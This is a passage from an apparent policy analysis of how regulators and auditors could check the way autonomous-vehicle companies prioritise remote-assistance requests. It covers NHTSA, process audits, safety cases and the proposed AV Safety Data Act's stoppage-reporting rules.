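His report treats this number as a measure of how autonomous the vehicles are. It would be only indirectly useful for auditing who gets help first. If a company disclosed how often its cars request help and how long each answer takes, outsiders could work out how close its operators are to their limit on a normal day. They still wouldn't know what happens beyond that limit, or who has to wait. The topics listed in the report don't include waiting times or the order in which cars get help.

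The refusals led Markey (2026) to ask NHTSA on 31 March to investigate the companies' remote assistance, though he acknowledged that remote operators may be an important safeguard. NHTSA could find a bad priority rule if it asked for the queue logs from a day like 20 December, but it might instead investigate only the subjects of the senator's report, such as licences and latency.

### Industry guidance and process audits

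Companies can also invite outsiders to check their remote assistance. In her interview with Yoshida, the lawyer Susanna Gallun mentioned guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and process audits by the German testing company TÜV SÜD. Both cover remote assistance as a separate safety function, though Gallun said neither settles who counts as the driver.

A process audit checks whether a company has written procedures, trains its staff in them and follows them. It could reveal that a company has no priority rule, or that operators ignore the one it has. But a company could pass while always helping its most profitable district first, if it documented that rule and trained its staff in it. Auditors would have to judge the rule itself to find that fault, and examine the waiting times it produces, preferably those from the company's worst day.

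A safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its purpose, could have the same weakness. The draft SELF DRIVE Act in the House of Representatives relies on safety cases. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected at a hearing that companies wouldn't have to submit them routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. A regulator who did read one would learn about the queue only if the company had to explain what it does when all its operators are busy. At the same hearing, Representative Lori Trahan asked for more data on unexpected stops and their effect on emergency crews.

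### The AV Safety Data Act

The U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026), a bill Markey introduced in January, would provide such data by requiring companies to report every "unplanned stoppage event" to NHTSA each month. The term covers a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane and can't go on without help, and one that interferes with public transport, emergency crews or road works. Unlike California's definition, it has no minimum duration. Companies would have to state how many seconds each event lasted and, if they intervened, how many seconds passed before they did. NHTSA would publish the data in machine-readable form and couldn't scale back the reporting for ten years.

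| Information | CPUC staff proposal, 2023 | California's current rules | AV Safety Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the vehicle stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When the company responded remotely | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effect on emergency crews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other requests waiting | No | No | No |
| Rank and reason | No | No | No |
| Open to the public | Not stated | Companies can claim confidentiality | Yes |

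Of these three, the bill would do most to expose a bad priority rule. After a blackout, anyone could compare how long the company took to respond to cars blocking emergency crews and to cars blocking only other traffic. If it took 14 minutes to respond to cars blocking emergency crews and three minutes to respond to the others, something went wrong, but the company could still say that its rule was sound and that nobody had told it about the emergency crews.

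The bill also doesn't define "intervention", so a company might count an automatic message to the passenger as its response. Congress could close most of these gaps by defining the term as the moment a person starts working on the vehicle's problem, and by requiring each report to include the urgency class the software had assigned and the number of other requests waiting.
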